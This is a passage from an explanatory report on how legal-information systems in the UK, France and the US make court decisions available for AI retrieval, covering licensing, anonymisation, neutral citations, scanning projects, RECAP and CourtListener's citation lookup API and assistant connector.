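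The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* lists the remaining gaps in its collection of judgments. Coverage of most High Court judgments starts in 2003. The Crown Courts, County Courts and magistrates' courts do not routinely send in their judgments, and the service does not cover Scotland or Northern Ireland. Many lower-court decisions are spoken and never transcribed, so no database could hold them. According to the page, a judgment in the collection may also have been appealed even if no appeal ruling appears there.

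BAILII fills some of these gaps, since it receives cases from all of the United Kingdom and from Ireland. People may copy and distribute its judgments free of charge, but BAILII forbids users to store the web versions or include them in another computer program's output, both of which a retrieval system normally does.

### A second licence for computational analysis

The Crown owns the copyright in British judgments, whereas American judges' opinions have no copyright. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone copy, publish and sell British judgments, but "computational analysis" requires a separate licence. The National Archives' *When you need permission* defines this as using software to search the records in bulk and identify, extract or enrich their contents, and lists AI training as an example.

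A lawyer may therefore download one judgment and ask an AI assistant to summarise it, but a developer who wants to index the whole collection has to apply. An AI agent that opens one judgment to answer a question is harder to classify. This is probably ordinary use, since the guidance allows people to download judgments individually as needed, but an agent that opened thousands a day would look much more like bulk searching.

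Applying is free and may take a few weeks. *What you need to apply for a licence*, from Britain's National Archives, describes a form with 29 questions, including one on whether the product will give fully automated legal advice. Applicants must explain how they will meet nine principles on matters such as privacy, bias and the dignity of the courts. Applicants must also say whether they will tell users how the limits of the collection affect the results, and the principles require licence holders to acknowledge that the collection is incomplete.

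The Archives rarely refuse a licence. By April 2025, they had rejected one application and granted 34 five-year licences and six one-year research licences, according to *Find case law licenses*, their response to an information request. These figures leave out developers who never applied. The licence holders included LexisNexis, but also a free question-answering service for the public, a retrieval tool for law students and Leya, now called Legora. Small developers can get the same judgments as a large publisher, which they cannot do in Quebec.

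The rejected applicant wanted to tell people, yes or no, whether a named person had a record for serious crimes. In *Transactional and R&D licences*, the Archives explain that this could undermine the law on rehabilitating offenders, and that a "no" based on an incomplete set of judgments would not be conclusive.

### Keeping names out of search engines

The British rules distinguish publicly available information from readily available information. A neighbour can visit Find Case Law and read about someone's bankruptcy, but the Archives don't want the judgment to appear when an employer types that person's name into a search engine. They therefore forbid search engines to index the documents and forbid licence holders to expose the text to search engines.

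This protects people, but it also affects AI assistants that have no licence of their own. An assistant that relies on a general search engine may find a law firm's article about a judgment more easily than the judgment itself.

Courts sometimes revise or withdraw judgments, and anyone who republishes them must make the same change. The Archives email licence holders when a judgment is taken down and provide a feed of changes. This rule is much easier to follow for retrieval than for training, because a developer can delete a document from a search index in seconds but cannot easily remove it from a model already trained on it. HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts of England and Wales, requires a similar licence to analyse court hearing lists by computer.

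### France removes the names first

France protects privacy mainly by editing court decisions before publishing them. A 2016 law on digital government required courts to publish their decisions for free, and they have been starting to do so in stages, beginning with the highest courts. The Cour de cassation, the top court for civil and criminal cases, runs a public database, Judilibre, with an API. Its decisions carry a European Case Law Identifier, which gives the country, court, year and a number. Developers may reuse the published decisions commercially and in bulk.

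A 2019 law requires the courts to remove the names of parties and other private individuals, along with other identifying details that would threaten someone's safety or privacy. Software can find most names, but people have to check its work because a single missed name may identify a family. This is one reason publishing every decision takes years. Losing these details usually matters little for legal research, because a rule about late rent, for example, does not depend on the tenant's name.

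The 2019 law also forbids anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how individual judges behave, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges or help litigants choose a favourable court. An AI system may therefore quote a judge's ruling but not report how often that judge sides with employers. Critics object that the ban prevents the public from detecting bias.

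### Which barriers come back

| | Canada: CanLII | United Kingdom: Find Case Law | France: Judilibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All Canadian courts, over 3 million documents including statutes | Mainly higher courts of England and Wales, mostly since 2001–2003 | Highest court first, others in stages |
| Citation | Neutral | Neutral | European identifier, or date and case number |
| Bulk machine access | Only with CanLII's consent | Free licence, after an application | Open |
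| Main limit on reuse | Website terms | Nine principles; no search-engine indexing | No profiling of judges |
| Likely effect on AI | Outside tools depend on much smaller collections | Licensed tools can index everything published | Tools can index everything published, without parties' names |

Public publication removes the charge for reading a decision and, for recent cases, the need for a private company's citation. A website's terms or a government licence can still restrict bulk copying. A licence is the lesser obstacle if the state grants it to nearly everyone and publishes its reasons for refusing, as Britain does. Canada's arrangement is closer to the American one, because the organisation with the best collection lets people read it for free but can stop others from indexing it.

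The French approach has the clearest advantage for AI retrieval because once the names are removed, the state has less reason to ask what each developer plans to do with the text. Removing names costs more at the start, and it would be hard to do for the millions of older judgments that name people.

None of the three approaches settles whether a decision is still good law. Canada comes closest to a free citator with Lexum's Reflex, which maps the links between CanLII's decisions. But CanLII's ban on bulk downloading makes it hard for an outside AI system to check those links at scale. A British developer can copy every judgment on Find Case Law but must still find the appeals and classify how later cases treated each decision, or buy that information from a publisher.

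## Which open-law remedies work for AI retrieval?

The United States has no national service that gathers every court's decisions and releases them for copying. Courts, libraries and the nonprofit Free Law Project have worked on separate parts of the problem. Some courts number their own decisions, Harvard scanned the printed reporters, and PACER users share the filings they buy. Most of these remedies were first meant to help people read one case at a time. A retrieval system needs the same texts in bulk, with reliable labels, and the remedies differ considerably in how far they meet those needs.

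### Neutral citations

A court that wants neutral citations has to pass a rule allowing them, number its decisions from 1 each year, and number the paragraphs. Free Law Project's *The Case for Neutral Citations in the Law* gives the example of 2024 N.H. 1, the first decision of New Hampshire's Supreme Court in 2024. A lawyer citing its fifth and sixth paragraphs adds "¶¶ 5-6".

Court-assigned citations save readers time as well as making them less dependent on the publisher. The Illinois Supreme Court filed a defamation decision, *Glorioso v. Sun-Times Media Holdings*, on 21 November 2024 with its official citation, 2024 IL 130137. Martin (2025), in *Open and Timely Public Access to Final, Citable U.S. Case Law*, reports that Google Scholar, Justia and CourtListener soon had the decision with that citation. Lawyers had no such citation for *UpCodes* when the Third Circuit posted its opinion.

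Paragraph numbers help a retrieval system more than the citation does. When the software splits an opinion into passages, it can store the paragraph number with each one, so the answer can cite a place that any reader can find in any copy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the AI checkers did worst on wrong page references, because official page numbers are scarce outside Westlaw and Lexis. Paragraph numbers would remove most of that difficulty for new decisions.

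Some states' systems are less useful to software than New Hampshire's. Illinois and Louisiana use the docket number in place of a yearly count, so a gap in the numbers doesn't show that a decision is missing. Ohio runs one sequence for all its courts. 2025-Ohio-718 is a decision of an intermediate appeals court and 2025-Ohio-719 covers several orders of the state's Supreme Court, so the citation doesn't show which court decided the case or whom the decision binds. In Washington, the publisher of the printed reports adds the paragraph numbers, and the copies on the court's website lack them.

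A few states also treat the later printed version as final and warn that it may contain revisions. A system could then give the right citation and paragraph but quote words that the court has since changed. Illinois avoids this by publishing its opinions only electronically and authenticating the files.

Most older decisions have no neutral citation. New Mexico has assigned neutral citations to decisions as far back as 1852, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court has done so back to 1890. Elsewhere, a system still needs the reporter's volume and page for decisions issued before the court adopted neutral citations.

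### Why most American courts still cite the books

Free Law Project lists 20 states with neutral citations. The list still includes North Carolina, whose Supreme Court introduced them in 2021 and withdrew them in January 2023, saying that numbering paragraphs was a burden. Martin sounds unconvinced. He notes that North Dakota's Supreme Court has numbered paragraphs for nearly three decades, and that an election had just changed the North Carolina court's political balance. He counts more than 20 states where a decision on a public website includes everything needed to cite it, but he includes states such as Nebraska, which publishes electronic volumes with final page numbers.

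At least 27 state high courts still treat a Thomson Reuters reporter as the official text. Martin found one federal district court that issues neutral citations, and no federal court of appeals that does.

West fought the reform from the start. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held a hearing on neutral citations in 1994, backed away when West opposed them, and adopted them six years later. Louisiana went ahead despite similar lobbying. The reformers also failed to agree on a format, so courts had to choose between several public systems and one private system that worked nationwide. States that had given up their own official reporters could not do what Nebraska did, because they had no public series to turn into electronic volumes.

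Martin's most persuasive explanation is that judges spend their days deciding cases, for which they have Westlaw, and have little reason to notice what it costs other people to read and cite the results. Neutral citations succeeded mainly where a judge or a member of the court's staff championed them. The complaint about paragraph numbering had some merit in the 1990s, when some word processors couldn't number paragraphs automatically, but it is a weak objection today.

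One court's adoption of vendor-neutral citations doesn't change how other courts cite its decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court commonly cites passages in North Dakota decisions by Thomson Reuters page number, even though the decisions have numbered paragraphs. A retrieval system therefore has to store both citations and link them to the same case.

### Harvard's Caselaw Access Project

A citation is useful only to someone who can get the text, and the text of older decisions was in books. Harvard Law School's library had the books, and the startup Ravel Law helped pay to scan them. According to an insider's history published by LegalTech Monitor (2024), Harvard's negotiators expected that a larger company might buy Ravel and insisted on terms that would oblige the buyer to continue. LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017, and Fortune (2018) reports that the new owner agreed to honour the deal.

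Harvard's library cut the books out of their bindings and scanned up to 500,000 pages a week (infoDOCKET, 2024), producing a collection of nearly seven million cases. Harvard released the cases in a form that suited programmers and left others to build search tools for ordinary readers, so the public has benefited mainly through sites such as CourtListener. Free Law Project spent years merging the data into its own collection and, according to its *Legal APIs and Data*, corrected more than a million items in the process.

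For AI retrieval, this is probably the most valuable of the American remedies. A developer can copy the whole collection, split and index it however it likes, and run as many searches as its hardware allows, without a publisher monitoring its queries. But LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* explains that Ravel received an exclusive commercial licence for eight years, with full free access not due until February 2024.

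The collection is also out of date. Harvard finished scanning in 2018, and a donation from Fastcase, a legal research company, extended the data only to 2020. It also omits opinions that courts published only electronically. It could contain at most one of the four rulings in the D.C. litigation over posted standards, the 2018 reversal, because the 2017 ruling has no reporter citation and the 2022 and 2023 rulings came too late. A system that searched only this collection could help answer many questions about fair use in 1990, but it would miss the decisions that matter most to a startup posting standards today.

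### Scanning the later reporters

Free Law Project is scanning books to fill the gap after 2018. Its scrapers already collect the text of new decisions from court websites, so the books mainly add the reporter citations and page breaks that those copies lack. In April 2026, Palin reported that the group had scanned over 200,000 pages and wanted to reach 2.5 million by the fall.

The books contain West's headnotes as well as the courts' opinions, and the *Ross* ruling has made copying headnotes riskier. Free Law Project wrote software to remove them, and *Blackletter*, the software's documentation, describes the steps. If a scan contains only images, the program first recognises the letters and adds a layer of text. An image-recognition model then marks regions of each page, such as headnotes, West's key icons, the bracketed numbers that tie a headnote to a passage, footnotes and page numbers.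 The program reads the page numbers, matches each case's title with a key icon to work out where the opinion begins and ends, and cuts the volume into separate opinions.

Blackletter can save each opinion in three versions: the untouched original, a copy with the headnotes and other editorial matter blacked out, and a "masked" copy for language models that shows only the text of the opinion. It also removes West's captions, the headings with the parties' names. That is more cautious than the Second Circuit's *HyperLaw* ruling seems to require, since the court found West's changes to such details too conventional to be protected by copyright.

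Mistakes in this process could lead to false statements about the law. If Blackletter misses a headnote, a model may quote West's editor as the judge. If it removes too much, a model reading the apparently complete opinion may wrongly report that the court never mentioned a case. A misread page number would produce a wrong citation for every quotation from that page. Free Law Project has tools that look for gaps and jumps in the page sequence, and Blackletter saves what it detected so that a person can correct it before publication. Some checking is necessary at this scale, because an error on one page in a thousand would affect 2,500 of the 2.5 million pages.

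It is unclear whether the group met its target. Starting in mid-April with 200,000 pages, it needed about 100,000 a week to finish by the start of autumn, or about 65,000 a week to finish by its end. Harvard had managed several times that rate, so the goal was realistic. But Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide* still describes the scanning as under way, and in early December Free Law Project still wrote on its home page that it hoped "to soon host the first open and comprehensive collection" of American case law. Neither source gives a page count.

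In *Volunteers Needed*, Reitman (2026) asked for volunteers to correct errors in some data between 23 November and 1 December, before the launch of an unnamed project. The work requires attention to detail and basic grammar, which would suit checking scanned text, but it could be something else. Even if the group has scanned all 2.5 million pages, it will have to keep buying and scanning new volumes for as long as courts cite them.

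### Sharing filings that somebody has bought

RECAP is a free browser extension that has collected federal court filings since 2009. When a user buys a document on PACER, the extension adds a copy to a public archive. Later users who look for that document on PACER see a free link to it. Free Law Project's *RECAP Suite* says the archive has tens of millions of PACER documents, including every opinion PACER offers for free.

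More than 30,000 people use the RECAP extension. Once one of them buys a document from PACER, other readers can get it for free. PACER still collects about $145 million a year, according to Reason's *Federal courts are running a surplus charging for public records* (2026), which shows why a nonprofit cannot simply buy everything on it.

January's fee rise need not stop people from contributing, because U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026) confirms the larger free allowance of 333 pages a quarter. If 30,000 people each downloaded that much without overlap, they could add nearly ten million pages a quarter for free. But most people probably download what their own cases or stories need.

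The archive therefore grows fastest where people are already paying attention. A filing in a famous copyright case is likely to appear within hours, while a short judgment in a prisoner's appeal may not appear for years, until somebody wants it. McAlister found that such judgments were also missing from the commercial databases. Free Law Project lets people request documents for others to buy, which could help researchers fill these gaps deliberately. Until they do, an AI system can infer little from an empty search of the archive in a neglected area of law.

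A system also has to treat most of these documents differently from decisions. A brief shows what a party argued, but it is poor evidence of the law. In the *Ross* appeal, both sides claimed in their filings that *UpCodes* supported them, and at least one had to be wrong. An index that does not separate briefs from opinions could give a model either claim as a statement of what *UpCodes* means.

On 17 November 2026, Free Law Project added Supreme Court filings dating back to 2000 to its archive, with funding from GlassCanon, a legal analytics company. Reitman (2026) says in *RECAP Grows* that new filings appear in the archive within minutes of the Court registering them. If Ross asks the Supreme Court to hear its case, the petition should appear there quickly. At launch, the group's connector for AI assistants did not yet include the collection, so an assistant could have missed a filing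 that anyone could find on the website. Dockets from the first state courts are due in 2027.

### Courts that deposit their own decisions

Nobody would need to scrape, scan or buy court decisions if courts sent them to an open collection. Free Law Project has offered this service since 2020. In 2022 it announced that it would host the opinions of Maine's Supreme Judicial Court and Tennessee's workers' compensation courts, and Palin says the Tennessee courts now upload theirs directly. Free Law Project also works with these courts to assign each decision a neutral citation when it comes out.

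For new decisions, direct deposit by courts solves more of the retrieval problem than any other remedy. The text comes from the court, so nobody has to run text recognition on a scan or remove headnotes, and the decision is searchable and citable on its first day. But few courts take part so far, and direct deposit doesn't help with their older decisions.

In California and New York, by contrast, commercial publishers produce the official reports under contract and, in return, run free public websites for them. Martin says the terms effectively prevent competing services from harvesting the data. A Californian can read the official text of a decision for free, but a developer who wants to index every decision has to look elsewhere, much as in Canada.

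### What a successful citation lookup proves

An AI system can check the citations in its answer against an open collection before anyone reads them. Lissner's *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* introduced Free Law Project's tool for this, an API that other programs can query, in April 2024, after a lawyer had filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT made up. The tool then had nearly ten million citations to compare against. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now lists 18,119,492. This exceeds the number of decisions in CourtListener because one decision can have several citations.

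The documentation gives the example of a sentence that begins "Obergefell v. Hodges (576 U.S. 644)" and says the case gave same-sex couples the right to marry. The program Eyecite identifies "576 U.S. 644" as a volume, a reporter and a page, and records its position in the text, from character 22 to character 34. It would also correct a nonstandard form such as "576 US 644". The tool then looks for a decision that begins on page 644 of volume 576. It finds one and returns CourtListener's record of the case with status 200 ("OK").

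If the sentence instead read, "Obergefell v. Hodges (576 U.S. 644) requires landlords to accept late rent", the tool would still return status 200 and the record for *Obergefell*, because the citation is the same and starts at the same character. The tool does not read the opinion, so it cannot check the claim about landlords. A wrong case name would also get through, since the lookup uses only the volume, reporter and page. Software can catch that mistake by comparing the name in the draft with the name in the returned record. But a person or a model has to read the opinion to find out whether it supports the sentence.

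The other status codes are easy to misread.

| Status | Example | What happened | What an AI system can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 576 U.S. 644 | One decision matched | "This citation matches *Obergefell v. Hodges*." |
| 300 | 1 H. 150 | More than one decision matched | "This could be *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* or *Fell v. Parke*." |
| 400 | 33 Umbrella 422 | The tool does not know the reporter | "CourtListener does not recognise this reporter." |
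| 404 | 1 U.S. 200 | The form is valid, but nothing matched | "CourtListener has no match for this citation." |
| 429 | The 251st citation in a request | The tool did not look it up | "This citation has not been checked." |

If a developer treats every result except 200 as a sign of fabrication, the program will wrongly flag the 251st citation in a long document as fabricated, when the tool has only reached its limit. Even a 404 is weak evidence of fabrication for a recent or obscure case. It can also go out of date, because the database has grown by more than 80 percent since 2024, so a system should record the date of each lookup.

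The tool accepts up to 64,000 characters at a time, or about 50 pages, and up to 60 valid citations a minute. It does not look up statutes, so a brief that cites an invented statute can still pass the check. It also does not look up law journals or short forms such as "id.", and it cannot match citations with a blank volume or page number, which some lawyers use for decisions not yet published in a reporter.

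### CourtListener inside Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Free Law Project's connector lets an assistant search the collection and open decisions while it answers, which makes the second step, reading the opinion, much easier. It came to Claude in May 2026. *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026) announced the ChatGPT version in September, and *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (Whiston) describes one for Google's product for legal departments and law firms. Other assistants can also use the connector if they support MCP, the open standard it is built on.

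O'Diah explains in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's* that the most popular functions, including search, alerts and citation checks, have their own tools. For everything else, the assistant gets two general tools. It uses one to look up what a part of the database contains and how to filter it, and the other to send the query. This gives the assistant far more freedom than Thomson Reuters' connector, which returns a finished memo. The assistant can also open an opinion to check whether an answer misstates the holding.

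Free use has tight limits. According to Free Law Project, an ordinary account allows 5 requests a minute, 50 an hour and 125 a day, and requests through the connector count toward the same limits. In the earlier example, 60 later opinions cited *Video Pipeline*. If the search and each opinion take one request, reading the 15 most important opinions takes 16 requests and at least three minutes. Reading all 60 takes 61 requests, so the assistant would reach the hourly limit with 11 opinions unread. It could do research of that size only twice a day.

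An assistant that reaches the limit should say so and list the opinions it didn't read. Otherwise a user might think "none of these opinions rejects the ruling" covers all 60.

*For 30 Days, We're Doubling Free and Member Access to Our AI* (Lissner, 2026) announced that the group would double the limits for 30 days in July, and the group doubled them again for two weeks in September. Paying members get more requests at any time. Legal aid organisations can get free group memberships, and so can individual students and academics with a university email address. A website that answers thousands of tenants a month would need a commercial agreement or a copy of the bulk data, which it could index on its own computers. The option to copy the data in bulk separates an open collection from a free service such as CanLII, which lets people read for free but forbids bulk copying.

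The connector supplies documents, but a model can still misread them or rely on an overruled case. The group's citator, which would help with the second problem, is not yet available. Whiston quotes a Google executive's overly generous claim that the integration connects AI with "verifiable legal truth". O'Diah is more careful, writing that the tool is most useful to people who already know how to work with legal data and doesn't solve the access-to-justice problem.

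### Depending on one nonprofit

By Free Law Project's own estimate, CourtListener has had more than 99.9 percent of American precedential decisions since 2023. That estimate can coexist with the decisions that Demir and Canbaz could not retrieve and the real citations that the lookup missed in the test by Liu and colleagues, because it covers only precedential decisions and a collection can hold the text of a decision without its reporter citation. A lookup for "172 F.4th 253" will fail if CourtListener has *UpCodes* only under its docket number. The scanning should fix many such failures. Unpublished appeals and trial-court orders are a separate gap, and no comparable estimate exists for them.

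The 99.9 percent figure would be easy to check independently. Researchers could draw a few thousand precedential decisions at random from courts' own lists and look each one up, since Free Law Project doesn't forbid automated searching. They should report the results by court, because coverage could be poor in one state even if the average is excellent.

Funding is a harder problem. Free Law Project depends on donations, memberships, grants and paid data services. Its newsletter, *FLP Insider* (2026), says more than 400 people a day open CourtListener accounts but only a tiny percentage donate. The project's year-end appeal offers to match gifts up to $50,000, a small sum beside the cost of scanning millions of pages. Any shortfall would probably first affect ongoing work, such as buying new volumes and repairing scrapers when courts redesign their websites.

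Companies have started to fill the gap, as GlassCanon did with the Supreme Court filings. Amazon gave $150,000 towards a portal for people without lawyers. Such funding is useful, but donors may prefer to fund new projects rather than the maintenance of existing ones.

Other products now rely on the same collection. In December 2025, HeinOnline, a research service that many law libraries buy, announced a case-law offering built on CourtListener, and Filevine built its citator on CourtListener's opinions. If a lawyer finds nothing through Claude's connector and then nothing on HeinOnline, the second search may add almost no evidence, because both may have the same gap. An AI system should name the underlying collection as well as the product, so users can tell when they are searching the same source twice.

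Depending on Free Law Project is less risky than depending on a private publisher. Its software is open source and its data is available in bulk, so if it closed or changed its terms, another group could carry on from a recent copy. That group would still have to find the staff and money to add new decisions.

### Building standards and research articles

Legal answers often depend on texts that are not court decisions. The builder in Philadelphia needs standard A252, and a lawyer in an injury case may need a medical study behind a journal's paywall. Some of the remedies work just as well for these texts.

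Identifiers carry over easily to standards and research articles. ASTM adds the year to a standard's number, so A252-10 is the 2010 edition. Most research articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that stays the same wherever the article appears. Anyone can look up a DOI for free and get the title, authors and journal. Like a citation lookup, this shows that the article exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Free public records of retracted articles can partly serve as a citator, though they don't show whether a later study failed to reproduce the result.

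For standards, the most useful lookup table would list which editions each city's code has adopted. Under *Feist*, nobody can copyright a fact such as which edition of A252 Philadelphia made binding, so volunteers could compile the table from public laws without copying any text from the standards. An AI system could then identify the right edition even when it cannot read the text, and warn a builder who is about to buy the wrong one.

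Copying the text itself is harder to extend to journal articles. Blackletter works because the opinions in a West volume are public once the software removes the private additions, whereas a journal article is private throughout. RECAP already has a small copyright problem, since lawyers may own copyright in their briefs, but a federal judge in New York held in 2014 that West and Lexis made fair use of briefs by putting them in their databases. A RECAP for journal articles would have a much weaker fair-use defence, because it would replace the copies that publishers sell.

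| Remedy | Court decisions | Standards made into law | Paywalled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | Neutral citation, in about 20 states | Number and year of edition | DOI |
| Free lookup | Citation Lookup API | Possible, but needs a table of adopted editions | Yes |
| Scanning and republishing | Allowed after removing headnotes | Perhaps fair use, for the adopted text only | Generally needs permission |
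| Sharing bought copies | RECAP | Perhaps fair use, for the adopted text only | Generally needs permission |
| Deposit by the source | A few courts | Some free reading rooms | Many authors' manuscripts |

A developer can rely on the fair use rulings for the text of standards that a law has adopted, but those rulings don't cover the many other standards.

Deposit works better for research than sharing does, because authors often keep the right to post their accepted manuscript, and some funders require them to. Since July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has required the manuscripts of papers it funds to be free as soon as the journal publishes the paper. Like a court's first PDF of an opinion, an accepted manuscript has the substance but lacks the final page numbers, and the published version may include later corrections. An AI system that has read the manuscript should cite it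 as the accepted manuscript.

When a paywalled article has no free copy in a repository, the system may have only the abstract. It can give the DOI and write, "The abstract reports that the treatment reduced pain. This answer is not based on the full article, which may describe limits on that result." The lawyer can then decide whether to buy the article.
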